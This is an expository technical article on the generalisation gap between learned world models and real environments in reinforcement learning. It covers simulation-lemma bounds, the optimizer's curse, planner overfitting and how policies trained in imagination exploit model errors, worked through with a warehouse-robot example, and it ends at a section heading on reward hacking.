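# The generalisation gap between learned world models and the real environment, and why it matters for policies trained in imagination

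## Learned simulators and the gap to reality

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that acts on its surroundings, improves by trial and error. The trials usually take place in the environment where the agent will work or in a simulator that engineers have written by hand. Another option is to fit a model to recorded real experience so that it predicts what happens next, and let the agent practise on those predictions. This approach goes back at least to Dyna, an architecture that Richard Sutton described in 1990. Researchers call such a model a world model, and the practice training in imagination. An agent can score well in imagination and then do badly in reality. The size of this gap depends on which situations the model predicts wrongly and whether training leads the agent into them.

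The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, found no agreement on what a world model should predict or how to build one. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, define it as a model that predicts, from a history of interaction and a candidate sequence of actions, how the task-relevant parts of the environment may change, whether in pixels, compressed features or physical variables. For training in imagination, a narrower definition is enough, in which a world model is learned from data and predicts the next state, and usually the reward, from the current state and action. This excludes video generators that take no actions as input, however lifelike their output, because an agent cannot practise choosing actions in them.

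### States, actions and returns

Take a warehouse robot that has to reach its charging dock. The *state* is everything that matters for what happens next: here, the tile the robot stands on and whether it is stuck. The *actions* are the four directions in which it can roll. The *reward* is a number that the designer attaches to each step, 1 for the step that reaches the dock and 0 for every other. A *policy* is the rule by which the robot chooses its actions, such as "follow the outer aisle", and a *rollout* is the sequence of steps that results from running it. The *return* adds up the rewards along a rollout, with later ones counting for less:

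G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task has no end and favours policies that reach the goal sooner. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, also interprets 1−γ as the probability that the interaction stops at each step. The interaction then lasts about 1/(1−γ) steps on average, a number called the effective horizon. With γ = 0.95 it is 20 steps, or two seconds if each step takes a tenth of a second. Dreamer 4, the agent presented in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), uses γ = 0.997, which gives an effective horizon of about 333 steps.

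Suppose the robot, with γ = 0.95, has two routes. The outer aisle brings it to the dock on the 21st step, for a return of 0.95²⁰, or 0.36. A shortcut past the loading bay gets there on the 11th step, for a return that would be 0.95¹⁰, or 0.60. But the shortcut crosses a wet tile where the robot gets stuck for good three times in four. Its average return is therefore only 0.15, so taking the outer aisle is the better policy. Murphy writes J(π, M) for the average return of a policy π in an environment M. The notation also applies when M is a learned model, and it is the easiest way to state the gap between imagination and reality.

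### The training loop

In *Transformers Are Sample-Efficient World Models*, Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret (2022) train an agent, IRIS, by repeating three steps. They run the current policy in the real environment and store the experience. They update the world model on the stored experience to better predict the next observation, the reward and the end of an episode. Then they improve the policy in imagination. Only the world model learns directly from real experience. In *On Training in Imagination*, Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) similarly define the method as updating a policy on rollouts that a learned dynamics model generates and a learned reward model scores. The policy updates do not use the real environment.

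Alternating between collecting data, fitting the model and training the policy is called the Dyna loop, though Murphy points out that Sutton's original version also trained the policy on the real data. Some projects go through the loop only once. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) recorded 10,000 rollouts of an agent acting at random in the video game VizDoom, fitted a model to them, trained a controller with 1,088 parameters inside the model, and then ran the controller in the real game. They expected harder tasks to need many rounds, because an agent can reach some parts of a world only after learning how. Dreamer 4 also goes through the loop once, but it learns from far richer data, a fixed set of recordings of people playing Minecraft.

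Suppose that warehouse staff first drive the robot along the outer aisle a few hundred times, so the recordings contain only dry tiles. A model fitted to them predicts that the robot advances one tile whenever its wheels turn, and nothing in the data contradicts this for the tile by the loading bay. In imagination, the shortcut is worth 0.60 and the outer aisle 0.36, so the policy learns to take the shortcut. Once deployed, the robot usually gets stuck.

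### Forms of imagined experience

In the most literal form of training in imagination, the agent plays whole episodes inside the model. Ha and Schmidhuber did this with VizDoom, where the agent has to dodge fireballs for as long as it can, up to 2,100 steps. Their model also predicted the agent's death, so a game could begin and end without the real program. Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, also uses long imagined episodes, of 1,400 steps, in a battle game between two teams of five heroes. These episodes are free-running, meaning the model predicts every state after the start.

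Many other systems run the model for only a few steps at a time. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced one such method, model-based policy optimisation. The algorithm draws a state from the store of real experience, runs the current policy in the model for k steps from that state, adds the simulated steps to the policy's training data, and starts again from another real state. The length of a rollout therefore does not depend on the length of the task. Sutton's Dyna is the case k = 1. Janner and colleagues chose short rollouts to limit the effect of the model's errors.

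The Dreamer family also starts its imagined rollouts from real experience, but runs them in a compressed space. Its world model reduces camera or screen images to a latent state, a compact set of numbers, and predicts the next latent state and reward without having to generate an image. The policy takes the latent state as input. Kieto gives 15 to 20 steps as the usual length of these rollouts, and the same figure for IRIS and DIAMOND, whose policies use predicted images instead.

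Fifteen steps cover only a small part of an effective horizon of several hundred. To account for the rest, the algorithm adds a learned value function's estimate of the return still to come from the state where the rollout stops. In IRIS and Dreamer 4, the value function is itself trained on imagined rewards. A short rollout therefore limits how far any one chain of predictions can drift, but it does not keep the model's errors out of the long-range estimate.

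An agent can also use a world model to plan while it acts, looking ahead as a chess program does. Wang and colleagues count such planning among the main uses of these models. Planning uses the same predictions, but the agent need not learn a policy from them.

### Why anyone accepts the risk

Trial and error takes a great deal of experience. Micheli and colleagues cite months of play for an earlier Dreamer on Atari games and thousands of years for OpenAI Five, which played the battle game Dota 2. An agent can gather experience faster than real time in a game program, but not in a warehouse. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, note that each attempt by a real robot takes time, equipment and energy, and often needs a person to supervise it and put things back. A failed attempt may also break an object or leave the robot unable to continue its plan. Hafner and colleagues add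 that a half-trained agent is often unsafe to run in the physical world, so they learn from recordings.

Imagined experience is easier to obtain than real experience. IRIS had the equivalent of two hours of play per Atari game and beat the human reference score on 10 of 26 games. Kieto's model produced about 135,000 agent steps per second on eight graphics processors, in a project that used $382 of cloud computing. But training in imagination does not always save real experience. Kieto's system still played about 46,000 real games, most of them to find out which version of the policy was good, because scores inside the model were not enough to tell.

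### One-step and multi-step prediction error

Let f be the real dynamics, so that sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ), and let g be the world model's version of f. The *one-step prediction error* compares the two from the same true state:

e(sₜ, aₜ) = ‖g(sₜ, aₜ) − f(sₜ, aₜ)‖

The bars stand for distance. For the *multi-step prediction error*, also called open-loop error, the model starts from a true state and after that receives only its own predictions, together with the actions that the agent really took:

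ŝ₀ = s₀,  ŝₖ₊₁ = g(ŝₖ, aₖ),  eₖ = ‖ŝₖ − sₖ‖

For k = 1 the two definitions agree. From the second step on, eₖ combines a new one-step error with the previous error after the model has propagated it, and whether the error grows depends on these two parts. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) describes this split for latent states. In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) use the squared distance at each step, after rescaling every state variable to run from 0 to 1 so that positions and velocities can be summed.

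When the environment is random, the model predicts a probability for each possible outcome, and the natural measure of its error is total variation distance, the amount of probability it puts in the wrong place. On the wet tile, the warehouse model gives moving on a probability of 1, but the true probability is 1/4, so the one-step error there is 0.75.

A single number for a model's one-step error depends on how the errors in different states are combined. Janner and colleagues average over the states that the data-collecting policy visits, while Timor and colleagues take the worst case over all states and actions. For the warehouse model, the average is 0 and the worst case is at least 0.75. The error that matters for the robot is the error in the states its new policy will visit. The difference between those states and the ones in the training data is called *distribution shift*.

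Multi-step error is measured with the actions fixed, so it is a fair test of the model by itself. Kieto's comparison tool starts the real game and the imagined one from the same state and gives both the same recorded actions from all ten heroes, so any divergence comes from the model. In imagined training, the policy reacts to predicted states, so once those are wrong, its choices differ as well.

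### The gap itself

Write M for the real environment and W for the world model. The gap for a policy π is its imagined return minus its real return:

gap(π) = J(π, W) − J(π, M)

A positive gap means that the policy does better in the model than in the real environment. For the robot's shortcut, the gap is 0.60 − 0.15 = 0.45. Wrong dynamics and wrong rewards can each produce a gap, and Timor and colleagues treat them as separate errors, each requiring its own data.

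The generalisation gap differs from the loss caused by choosing a worse policy. If π* is the best policy in the real environment, the loss from choosing π is J(π*, M) − J(π, M), which for the shortcut is 0.36 − 0.15 = 0.21. Either quantity can be large while the other is zero. If the model has perfect dynamics but predicts a reward of 2 for docking instead of 1, every imagined return doubles and the outer aisle has a gap of 0.36, but the robot still picks the right route. If the staff mop the floor dry after the model has learned that the tile is slippery, the robot takes the long route and earns exactly what the model predicted, which is 0.24 less than it would have earned on the dry shortcut. An experiment that reports only the gap therefore doesn't show whether the policy is good.

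Supervised learning has its own "generalisation gap", the difference between a model's loss on its training examples and its loss on fresh examples from the same source. Janner and colleagues include this sampling error in their analysis but separate it from the error that arises when the updated policy reaches unfamiliar states. The warehouse model would pass the supervised test, since fresh recordings from the outer aisle look like the old ones. Kieto had the same problem on a larger scale. A model that predicted the right rate of tower falls on its training corpus predicted 1.79 times the real number on the trained policy's own games.

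The "sim-to-real gap" in robotics concerns simulators written by people, whose errors come from what engineers left out or set wrongly, such as friction or motor delay. A learned simulator's errors depend on its data, and new recordings can correct them without anyone having to identify the missing physics. A policy can face both gaps. In much of this literature the "real environment" is itself a program, such as VizDoom, an Atari game or Minecraft, so a policy that transfers to it from a world model has still not been tested in the physical world.

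The gap has four sources. The model may fit poorly even on the distribution its training data came from, because the data are few or noisy or the network is too small. Under distribution shift, the policy reaches states that the data do not cover, where a fixed simulator fails most often, according to *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026). Errors compound when each wrong prediction becomes the input to the next, so one early mistake affects every later prediction. The optimiser can also raise imagined return by exploiting the model's errors, as when Ha and Schmidhuber's agent learned to move in a way that kept the imagined monsters from shooting.

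## What one-step error implies for returns: the theoretical bounds

Engineers usually train a world model to predict one step ahead, but the gap between imagined and real return builds up over a whole rollout. The *simulation lemma* bounds the difference between a policy's return in the model and its return in the real environment in terms of the model's maximum one-step error.

Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, proved the original version for an exploration problem. Their agent starts in an unknown environment with finitely many states and counts how often it has tried each action in each state. A state becomes "known" once these counts are high enough. The agent then plans in a model of the known states, with all other states merged into a single state that gives no reward and that the agent cannot leave. The lemma guarantees that a policy's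 return in this model is close to its real return as long as the policy stays among the known states.

The original condition requires every reward and transition probability in the model to lie within a tolerance α of its true value. Every policy's return in the model then lies within ε of its real return, provided α is at most a constant times (ε/(N·T·G))², where N is the number of states, T the horizon and G the largest return possible within it. Kearns and Singh only needed α to shrink polynomially as the problem grows, because the number of visits the agent has to make then grows polynomially too. For a warehouse of 100 tiles with γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.1, the constants in their proof require each probability to be right to within one part in a trillion.

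### The lemma in steps

Later researchers replaced the entry-by-entry condition with one on the whole distribution of next states, which makes the lemma both stronger and easier to derive. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, set out the now standard proof. Fix a policy, and let V(s) be its average return from state s in the real environment and V̂(s) its average return from s in the model. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so neither return can exceed 1/(1−γ). Let ρ be the model's largest reward error in any state, and δ the largest total variation distance in any state between the true and the predicted distribution of the next state. (Lobel and Parr's formulas use the sum of absolute differences, which is 2δ.)

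The return from a state is the reward there plus γ times the average return from the next state. This holds in the real environment, with true reward r and true distribution P, and in the model, with r̂ and P̂. Subtracting one equation from the other, and adding and subtracting the average of V under P̂, gives

V(s) − V̂(s) = [r − r̂] + γ[average of V under P − average of V under P̂] + γ[average of V − V̂ under P̂]

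The reward difference is at most ρ. The averages of V under P and P̂ differ only because the model puts a fraction δ of the probability in the wrong place. At worst it moves that fraction from a state worth 1/(1−γ) to a state worth nothing, so the averages differ by at most δ/(1−γ). What remains is the same gap one step later, which cannot exceed D, the largest gap in any state. So D ≤ ρ + γδ/(1−γ) + γD, and solving for D gives the lemma:

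D ≤ ρ/(1−γ) + γδ/(1−γ)²

Reward errors add up over one effective horizon. The effect of dynamics errors grows with the square of the effective horizon, because the model can make one at every step and each can affect all the rewards that follow. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the dynamics term in the bound by 110.

Anyone who unrolls the recursion, instead of replacing each part by its largest value, ends up with an equation. Jamieson, in a 2026 lecture at the University of Washington, states it for a model with the correct rewards:

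Q − Q̂ = γ(I − γP̂)⁻¹(P − P̂)V

Here Q is the return after a given first action, and (P − P̂)V is the one-step error in each state, measured by its effect on the true return. The inverse matrix sums these effects over the states the policy visits in the model, giving later visits less weight. On the warehouse robot's shortcut, only the wet tile contributes. The model misplaces 0.75 of the probability there, and reaching the far side of the tile is worth 0.60 when discounted back to the start, so the equation gives the exact gap, 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45. Even if we use the fact that docking is rewarded only once, so no return can exceed 1, the lemma's worst-case derivation only limits the gap to 0.95 × 0.75/0.05 = 14.25.

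### Probability that can go astray only once

Much of this slack comes from double counting. The derivation adds another δ of misplaced probability at every step, as if none had been misplaced already. With δ at 1%, the total reaches 100% after 100 steps and an impossible 200% after 200. The bound on the gap can therefore exceed the largest possible return. At Dreamer 4's γ of 0.997, this happens once δ passes 0.3%.

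Lobel and Parr track the *overlap* instead, meaning the probability that the model and the real environment put on the same states. It starts at 1. A one-step distance of δ means that each step preserves at least a fraction 1−δ of whatever overlap is left, so after t steps the overlap is still at least (1−δ)ᵗ. With a 1% error that is 37% after 100 steps and 13% after 200. On the overlapping part, the model and reality disagree by at most ρ per step. On the rest, the worst case is that one of them pays 1 and the other 0. Adding this up over all steps, with discounting, gives

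D ≤ 1/(1−γ) − (1−ρ)/(1−γ(1−δ))

This bound never exceeds 1/(1−γ), the largest possible return. For very small errors it reduces to the older formula, so the older formula is the tightest possible bound proportional to the error.

Lobel and Parr also show that no one can improve their bound under the same assumptions, by constructing a case that reaches it. In the real environment, one state gives a reward of 1 at every step forever and another gives 0 forever. The model has the right rewards but predicts a small chance, at each step, of moving from the first state to the second. With γ = 0.99, a 1% chance is enough to cut the return from 1/(1−0.99) = 100 in the real environment to 1/(1−0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 50.3 in the model.

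| γ | Effective horizon | Real return | Return in the model | Gap | Limit from the older lemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 10 | 9.17 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 100 | 50.3 | 49.7 | 99 |
| 0.997 | 333 steps | 333 | 77.1 | 256 | 1,108 |

At γ = 0.9 the same leak lowers the return by 8%, and the older lemma is nearly exact. The leak acts like extra discounting. If 1−γ is the chance that the interaction stops at each step, the leak adds another chance of stopping, which lowers the model's discount factor from γ to 0.99γ. This has little effect when the interaction would last only ten steps on average.

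The assumptions treat the model and the environment alike, so the two can be swapped. If the real state leaks and the model predicts that it never does, the gap is just as large, but now the predicted return is 100 and the real return is 50.3. Overestimating the return is the dangerous case for training in imagination, and recordings of dry floor produce this kind of error in the warehouse model.

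Lobel and Parr also derive a version of the bound for undiscounted tasks of fixed length. With a 1% error per step, the return of a 15-step rollout can be off by at most about 1.0 out of a possible 15. The return of a 1,400-step episode, as in Kieto's battle game, can be off by 1,300 out of 1,400. Short rollouts are therefore much safer, apart from errors introduced by the value function.

### Data from an older policy

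Both versions of the lemma take δ as the worst case over all states, which nobody can measure for a neural network trained on recordings. Janner and colleagues build their theorems on the average error under the data-collecting policy, which an engineer can measure. Call it m, again a total variation distance. Because the policy changes during training, they also need the *policy shift* p, the largest total variation distance in any state between the action probabilities of the old policy and those of the new one. For a policy that runs in the model from start to finish, with rewards of at most 1, their theorem reads:

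real return ≥ imagined return − C, where C = 2γ(m + 2p)/(1−γ)² + 4p/(1−γ)

The proof first compares the new policy's real return with the old policy's real return, then compares the old policy's real return with the new policy's return in the model. The policy changes in both comparisons, so p counts twice, while the model's error counts once. If training raises the imagined return by more than C, the real return is guaranteed to improve. But with γ = 0.99 and both m and p at 0.01, C is 598 in a setting where no return can exceed 100, so no policy could improve enough to meet this condition.

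Shorter rollouts ought to help. For the k-step rollouts from real states that their own algorithm uses, Janner and colleagues show that the imagined return can exceed the real one by at most

2[γᵏ⁺¹p/(1−γ)² + (γᵏ + 2)p/(1−γ) + k(m + 2p)/(1−γ)]

The terms with γᵏ account for the error from starting rollouts where the old policy went instead of where the new one would go, and they shrink as the rollout gets longer. The term with k accounts for the error from relying on the model. Lengthening the rollout by one step lowers the γᵏ terms by γᵏp/(1−γ) and raises the k term by (m + 2p)/(1−γ). Since γᵏ is never more than 1, each extra step adds at least twice as much error to the bound as it removes, even when the model makes no errors on the old policy's data. The bound is therefore smallest at k = 0, which means not using the model, as Janner and colleagues point out.

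The term 2p is responsible. The proof includes no assumption about how a model generalises, so it has to allow for the model being entirely wrong whenever the new policy acts differently from the old one. Real networks usually do better, and Janner and colleagues measured by how much. They trained a model on the states that one policy visited, went on improving the policy without retraining the model, and recorded the model's error on each intermediate policy. The error rose as the policy moved away from the one that had collected the data, but it rose more slowly when the model had been trained on more data. Extra data therefore improved the model near its training distribution as well as on it.

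This suggests replacing m + 2p by m′, the model's error on the states that the new policy visits, estimated as m plus p times the measured slope. The limit on the excess then simplifies to

2[γᵏp/(1−γ)² + k·m′/(1−γ)]

and an extra step is worthwhile as long as γᵏp is larger than m′. If the policy shift is 0.05, the model's error on the new states is 0.04 and γ is 0.99, the best rollout length is 23 steps. If the error on the new states exceeds the policy shift, the best length is again zero.

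Even this version gives no useful guarantee. In the example, it limits the excess to 978 at 23 steps, against 1,000 without the model, and the largest possible return is still 100. It does explain why there is a trade-off and in which direction more data moves it. The experiment plotted the model's training loss against the Kullback–Leibler divergence between policies, while the theorem needs both model error and policy difference measured as total variation distances. The curves therefore support the trend but don't supply the slope that the formula needs. Janner and colleagues chose the rollout lengths for their algorithm by experiment.

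### Errors measured as distances

Total variation distance suits environments with discrete states, such as tiles, but works badly for a robot arm that moves deterministically through continuous space. If the model misplaces the arm by a millimetre, the predicted and true distributions don't overlap, so the distance is 1, the same as for an error of a metre. Timor and colleagues therefore measure the error as an ordinary distance between predicted and true states, and ask how fast that distance can grow.

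The answer depends on Lipschitz constants. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving its input by some distance moves its output by at most L times that distance. Let F, R and A be the Lipschitz constants of the real dynamics, the reward and the policy. Let d be the largest distance between the model's next state and the true one, over all states and actions, and let ρ again be the largest reward error.

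Suppose the imagined state has drifted by some distance from the real one. The policy sees the wrong state and picks an action that is off by up to A times that distance, and the dynamics then stretch the error in the state and the error in the action by up to F. One step therefore multiplies the drift by at most K = F(1 + A) and adds a new error of at most d. After t steps the drift is at most d(1 + K + K² + … + Kᵗ⁻¹). At each step the imagined reward can be wrong because the reward model is wrong, or because the reward model is scoring the wrong state. Adding both up over time gives

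|J(π, M) − J(π, W)| ≤ ρ/(1−γ) + γR(1 + A)d/((1−γ)(1−γK))

The formula requires γK to be less than 1. Otherwise the drift can grow faster than discounting shrinks its effect, and the sum diverges. For the condition to hold at γ = 0.99, the real environment and the policy together must stretch a small difference by no more than about 1% per step. A legged robot would probably violate this condition, because a slightly late footfall can make it fall. Timor and colleagues leave the case of γK ≥ 1 open.

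This form has the advantage of giving the reward error and the dynamics error separate coefficients. With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and A = 0.25, the coefficient of the reward error is 100 whatever the dynamics, while that of the dynamics error is 245 when F is 0.4 and 12,375 when F is 0.8. Timor and colleagues conclude that it is worth learning representations in which the dynamics, the reward and the policy all vary gently, provided this does not increase the prediction error.

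They then tested the bound on 525 constructed cases, each with a small deterministic environment, a policy, a perturbed model and known constants. In 150 synthetic cases, the assumptions held everywhere. The other 375 were linear-quadratic problems, a textbook family in control theory, whose reward meets the Lipschitz condition only within a bounded region. The bound held in every case. The median ratio of the bound to the real gap was about 65 overall, 29 for the control problems and 286 for the synthetic cases. In both families, however, the gap in the worst case came within 0.1% of the bound, so no proof from the same assumptions could tighten the bound much in every case. The gap was less than a hundredth of the bound in about two thirds of the synthetic cases, and more than half of it in nearly all the rest.

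Timor and colleagues also used the formula to work out how to divide a data budget between recording transitions and labelling rewards. The split matters because the two errors can fall at very different rates as data is added. In their synthetic environment, ten times as much data cut the reward error by a factor of nine but the dynamics error by only about a fifth. With the worst-case constants, the recommended ratio of transitions to reward labels was about 2,000 times too high on the control problems. On a separate set of cases, they replaced those constants with the measured sensitivity of the return to each kind of error. The median mismatch there was about 5%, which shows that the worst-case constants caused the error and the formula's structure was sound.

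### Worst cases, averages and the choice of policy

The gap itself depends on far fewer states than these bounds cover. In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, Shmueli and Shperberg (2026) study teams of agents that learn in a world model while keeping a safety cost, such as the number of lost units, below a limit. They prove that the difference between real and imagined cost is exactly a discounted sum of two errors: the error in predicting the current cost, and the effect of a wrongly predicted next state on the model's estimate of future cost. Both are averaged over the states that the real system visits. Jamieson's equation instead averages over the states visited in the model and uses values from the real environment. In both equations, errors in states that the policy never reaches have no effect, and errors of opposite sign cancel.

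A guarantee derived from such an equation cannot assume that errors cancel, and Shmueli and Shperberg could not get a useful safety margin this way. For their 14-step rollouts at γ = 0.99, the margin exceeds any possible gap once the average transition error is above 0.16. They could not show that their model's error was below that figure. The best estimate from the training logs only bounded the total variation distance by a value above 1, which is uninformative because the distance cannot exceed 1. When they compared imagined and real cost directly, the model had underestimated cost in 17 of 18 training runs. The shortfall was 33% of the real cost in a StarCraft battle and 35% for a simulated running robot. Because they had no usable margin computed from model error, they set the penalty using the cost measured in real episodes.

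A bound larger than the highest possible return is weak evidence that a policy will fail, and in the 525 test cases the actual gap was often only a small fraction of the bound. The bounds do establish that a small one-step error does not guarantee a small gap over a long horizon unless something else about the environment or the policy helps. The two-state example proves this, because the loss in return actually occurs there.

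These bounds also cover only one policy at a time, limiting the gap between its return in the model and its return in reality, whereas training has to choose among policies. Lobel and Parr extend the argument to that choice. Let π* be the best policy in reality and π̂ the best one in the model. Since π̂ does at least as well as π* in the model, its return in reality can be lower than that of π* by at most the sum of their two gaps, and so by at most twice the bound. The warehouse robot loses 0.21 because the model ranks its two routes in the wrong order, which can't be detected from a bound on the size of the gaps.

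A worst-case error covers every policy that training could produce but can't be measured in a large environment, while an average error can be measured but is valid only for policies that visit roughly the states it was averaged over. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) proposes a standard between the two, which judges a simulator by its largest gap in return over all the policies of interest. This doesn't require matching whole trajectories. For example, a model that leaves out the static on a television in the room predicts the future badly but still gets every policy's return right. Matching only the return of the best policy is too little, because two environments can have the same best return and entirely different good policies. As a practical target, the paper recommends one-step error weighted towards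 the states that near-optimal or adversarial policies reach, and towards errors that change the return. These weights can't be fixed in advance, because the states depend on the policies that training will find, and those policies depend on the model.

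## Why optimising inside an imperfect model finds its errors

Training in imagination compares many policies and keeps those with the highest imagined return. If a model error inflates a policy's imagined return, training is more likely to keep that policy. A model can therefore be right on average across all policies and still overestimate the return of the one that training produces.

### Choosing the best of many estimates

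Suppose that 1,000 policies would all earn the same real return, and that the world model misjudges each by a normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The policy with the highest imagined return is then the one the model overrates most, by 3.2 on average. With 100 policies the average is 2.5, and with ten it is 1.5. These figures come from a formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024), which approximates the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution as (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴. The expected maximum grows slowly but without limit, reaching 4.9 for a million policies.

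*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the effect for managers who rank projects by estimated value. A manager who always picks the project with the highest estimate should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The chosen policy's estimated return is at least as high as that of the truly best policy, and its real return is at most as high. The model therefore overrates the chosen policy by at least as much as it overrates the best one, and its error on the best one averages zero because the estimates are unbiased.

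The expected overestimate is largest when the policies have equal real returns. For two equally good policies it is 0.56 standard deviations, but it falls to 0.21 if their real returns lie two standard deviations apart, because the better policy is then usually chosen for its real return rather than its error. Shared errors also reduce the overestimate, as Smith and Winkler pointed out, since an error that raises every estimate by the same amount cannot change which policy is chosen. Policies in a world model share many errors because they pass through the same states, so 1,000 policies amount to far fewer than 1,000 independent draws.

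When all the policies are equally good, the model overestimates the winner's return by 3.2, but no other choice would have earned more. If the real returns vary as well, also with standard deviation 1 around an average of 0, the winner among 1,000 policies has an average imagined return of 4.6 and an average real return of 2.3, while the best policy available would earn 3.2. Selection still finds a much better policy than a random pick, but that policy earns half of what the model predicted.

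Training also selects for model errors at every step within a rollout. Suppose a task has 20 steps with four equally good actions at each, and the model's reward prediction for every action has an independent error with standard deviation 0.1. For a policy fixed in advance, the sum of the 20 errors has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.45. A policy trained in the model picks the action with the largest of the four errors at each step. That error averages about 0.10, so the policy's predicted total reward is too high by about 2.1. This bias grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the random error of a fixed policy grows only with the square root.

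Checking the winner against a second model removes the bias if the errors are random and independent, but not if both models share the same errors. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, simulated the assignment of refugees to cities so that no assignment rule could raise employment above the level achieved by random assignment. A published method, which optimises the assignments and scores them using fitted models, still reported gains of about 60%. Bastani and colleagues also constructed examples in which the false gain can be arbitrarily large even though the models are accurate on held-out data and the scoring model is separate and fitted to separate data. In one example, the cause is regularisation, the standard practice of restraining a model so that it doesn't fit noise. Regularisation biases predictions in the same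 direction wherever data are scarce, so both models make the same mistake in the places that optimisation favours. Of 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that reported gains from data-driven decisions, 53 relied on this kind of scoring.

The warehouse robot has the same problem, since a second model fitted to new recordings of the outer aisle would also overrate the shortcut.

### Planner overfitting

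If selection causes the overestimate, choosing among fewer policies should reduce it. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) tested this by lowering the discount factor γ during planning. They first counted the policies that could be optimal under some dynamics for a given reward function. At γ = 0 there is only one, barring ties, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward in every state. Raising γ can add policies to the set but never removes any. Close to γ = 1, the set contains at least |A|^(|S|−2) policies, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. With ten states and two actions, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 deterministic policies.

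They then generated random environments of this size with a true discount factor of 0.99, estimated the dynamics from between 2 and 20 samples of each action in each state, and computed the best policy in the estimated model using various smaller discount factors. As the planning discount rose, the policy's return in the model kept rising, but its return in the real environment rose and then fell. With more samples, the best planning discount moved closer to 0.99. The pattern matches overfitting in supervised learning, with the set of candidate policies in place of the set of candidate models.

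Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, reproduced the result and named the problem *planner overfitting*. They also showed that it does not depend on the discount factor. If training can choose only from a restricted set of policies, the loss in real return is at most the loss from leaving out better policies, plus twice the largest gap between model and reality for any policy in the set. Enlarging the set can only shrink the first term and can only increase the second. They obtained nearly the same curve, mirrored, when they forced the policy to take random actions part of the time, which makes it harder to fit a plan closely to the model's errors.

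The theory explains the shape of the curve but cannot be used to choose the discount factor. For these ten-state environments, Jiang and colleagues' bound is lowest at γ = 0 until there are about 50,000 samples of every transition, but in the experiments an intermediate value was best with as few as five recorded trajectories of ten steps. The experiments also used tabular models, where each entry has its own sampling error. A neural network's errors are neither independent nor random, so a general argument has to work for any kind of error.

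### Exploitation as an inverted ranking

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) provides such an argument, starting from a definition based on how policies rank. Take a real environment M, a world model W with the same rewards, and a set of policies. The model is exploitable on that set if it contains two policies π and π′ such that

J(π, M) > J(π′, M)  and  J(π′, W) > J(π, W)

Switching from π to π′ then raises the imagined return and lowers the real one. The warehouse model is exploitable because the shortcut's return is 0.60 in the model but 0.15 in reality, while the outer aisle's is 0.36 in both. A model that misjudges every return by the same factor also has a gap, but it is not exploitable because it still ranks the routes correctly.

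The definition treats the model and the environment alike, so it also covers a model that is too pessimistic, such as one that still predicts a slippery tile after staff have dried the floor. Most researchers would not call that exploitation, because the policy gains nothing from the error.

### Why almost every wrong model has an inversion

If the robot takes the shortcut with probability q, its real return is 0.36 − 0.21q and its imagined return is 0.36 + 0.24q. Any increase in q raises the imagined return and lowers the real one, so a policy that takes the shortcut 50% of the time and one that takes it 51% of the time form an inverted pair.

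In a larger environment, a policy is a long list of action probabilities. With 100 tiles and four directions, the list has 300 free numbers, so each policy is a point in a 300-dimensional space. At every point, the real return and the imagined return each have a gradient, the direction in which that return rises fastest. Unless the two gradients point in exactly the same direction, some small change to the policy raises the imagined return and lowers the real one. Ranking policies by imagined return therefore puts the changed policy above the original, which is better in the real environment.

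A policy update can raise the imagined return and lower the real one even when their gradients differ only slightly. Suppose the imagined return rises by 1 per unit of some probability x and does not depend on another probability y, while the real return rises by 1 per unit of x and by 0.1 per unit of y. Raising x by 0.005 and lowering y by 0.1 then raises the imagined return by 0.005 and lowers the real one by the same amount.

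A model can therefore avoid inversions only if the gradients point in the same direction at every policy in the set. Both returns are ratios of polynomials in the action probabilities, because they solve a system of linear equations whose coefficients depend on those probabilities. The values of such a function in one small region determine it everywhere, so if the gradients point in the same direction throughout that region, they do so across the whole space. The imagined return then stays constant along any path on which the real return stays constant, and rises whenever the real return rises, so the model ranks every pair of policies correctly.

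The theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an *open set*, meaning that it includes at least one policy along with every policy whose action probabilities are slightly different. If the policies' returns vary both in the model and in the real environment, the model either ranks the policies exactly as the real environment does or is exploitable. This still holds when bad policies are left out, because the policies within any fixed distance of the best return contain an open set. So do the policies that take one favoured action in each state at least 99% of the time.

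### The parallel with reward hacking

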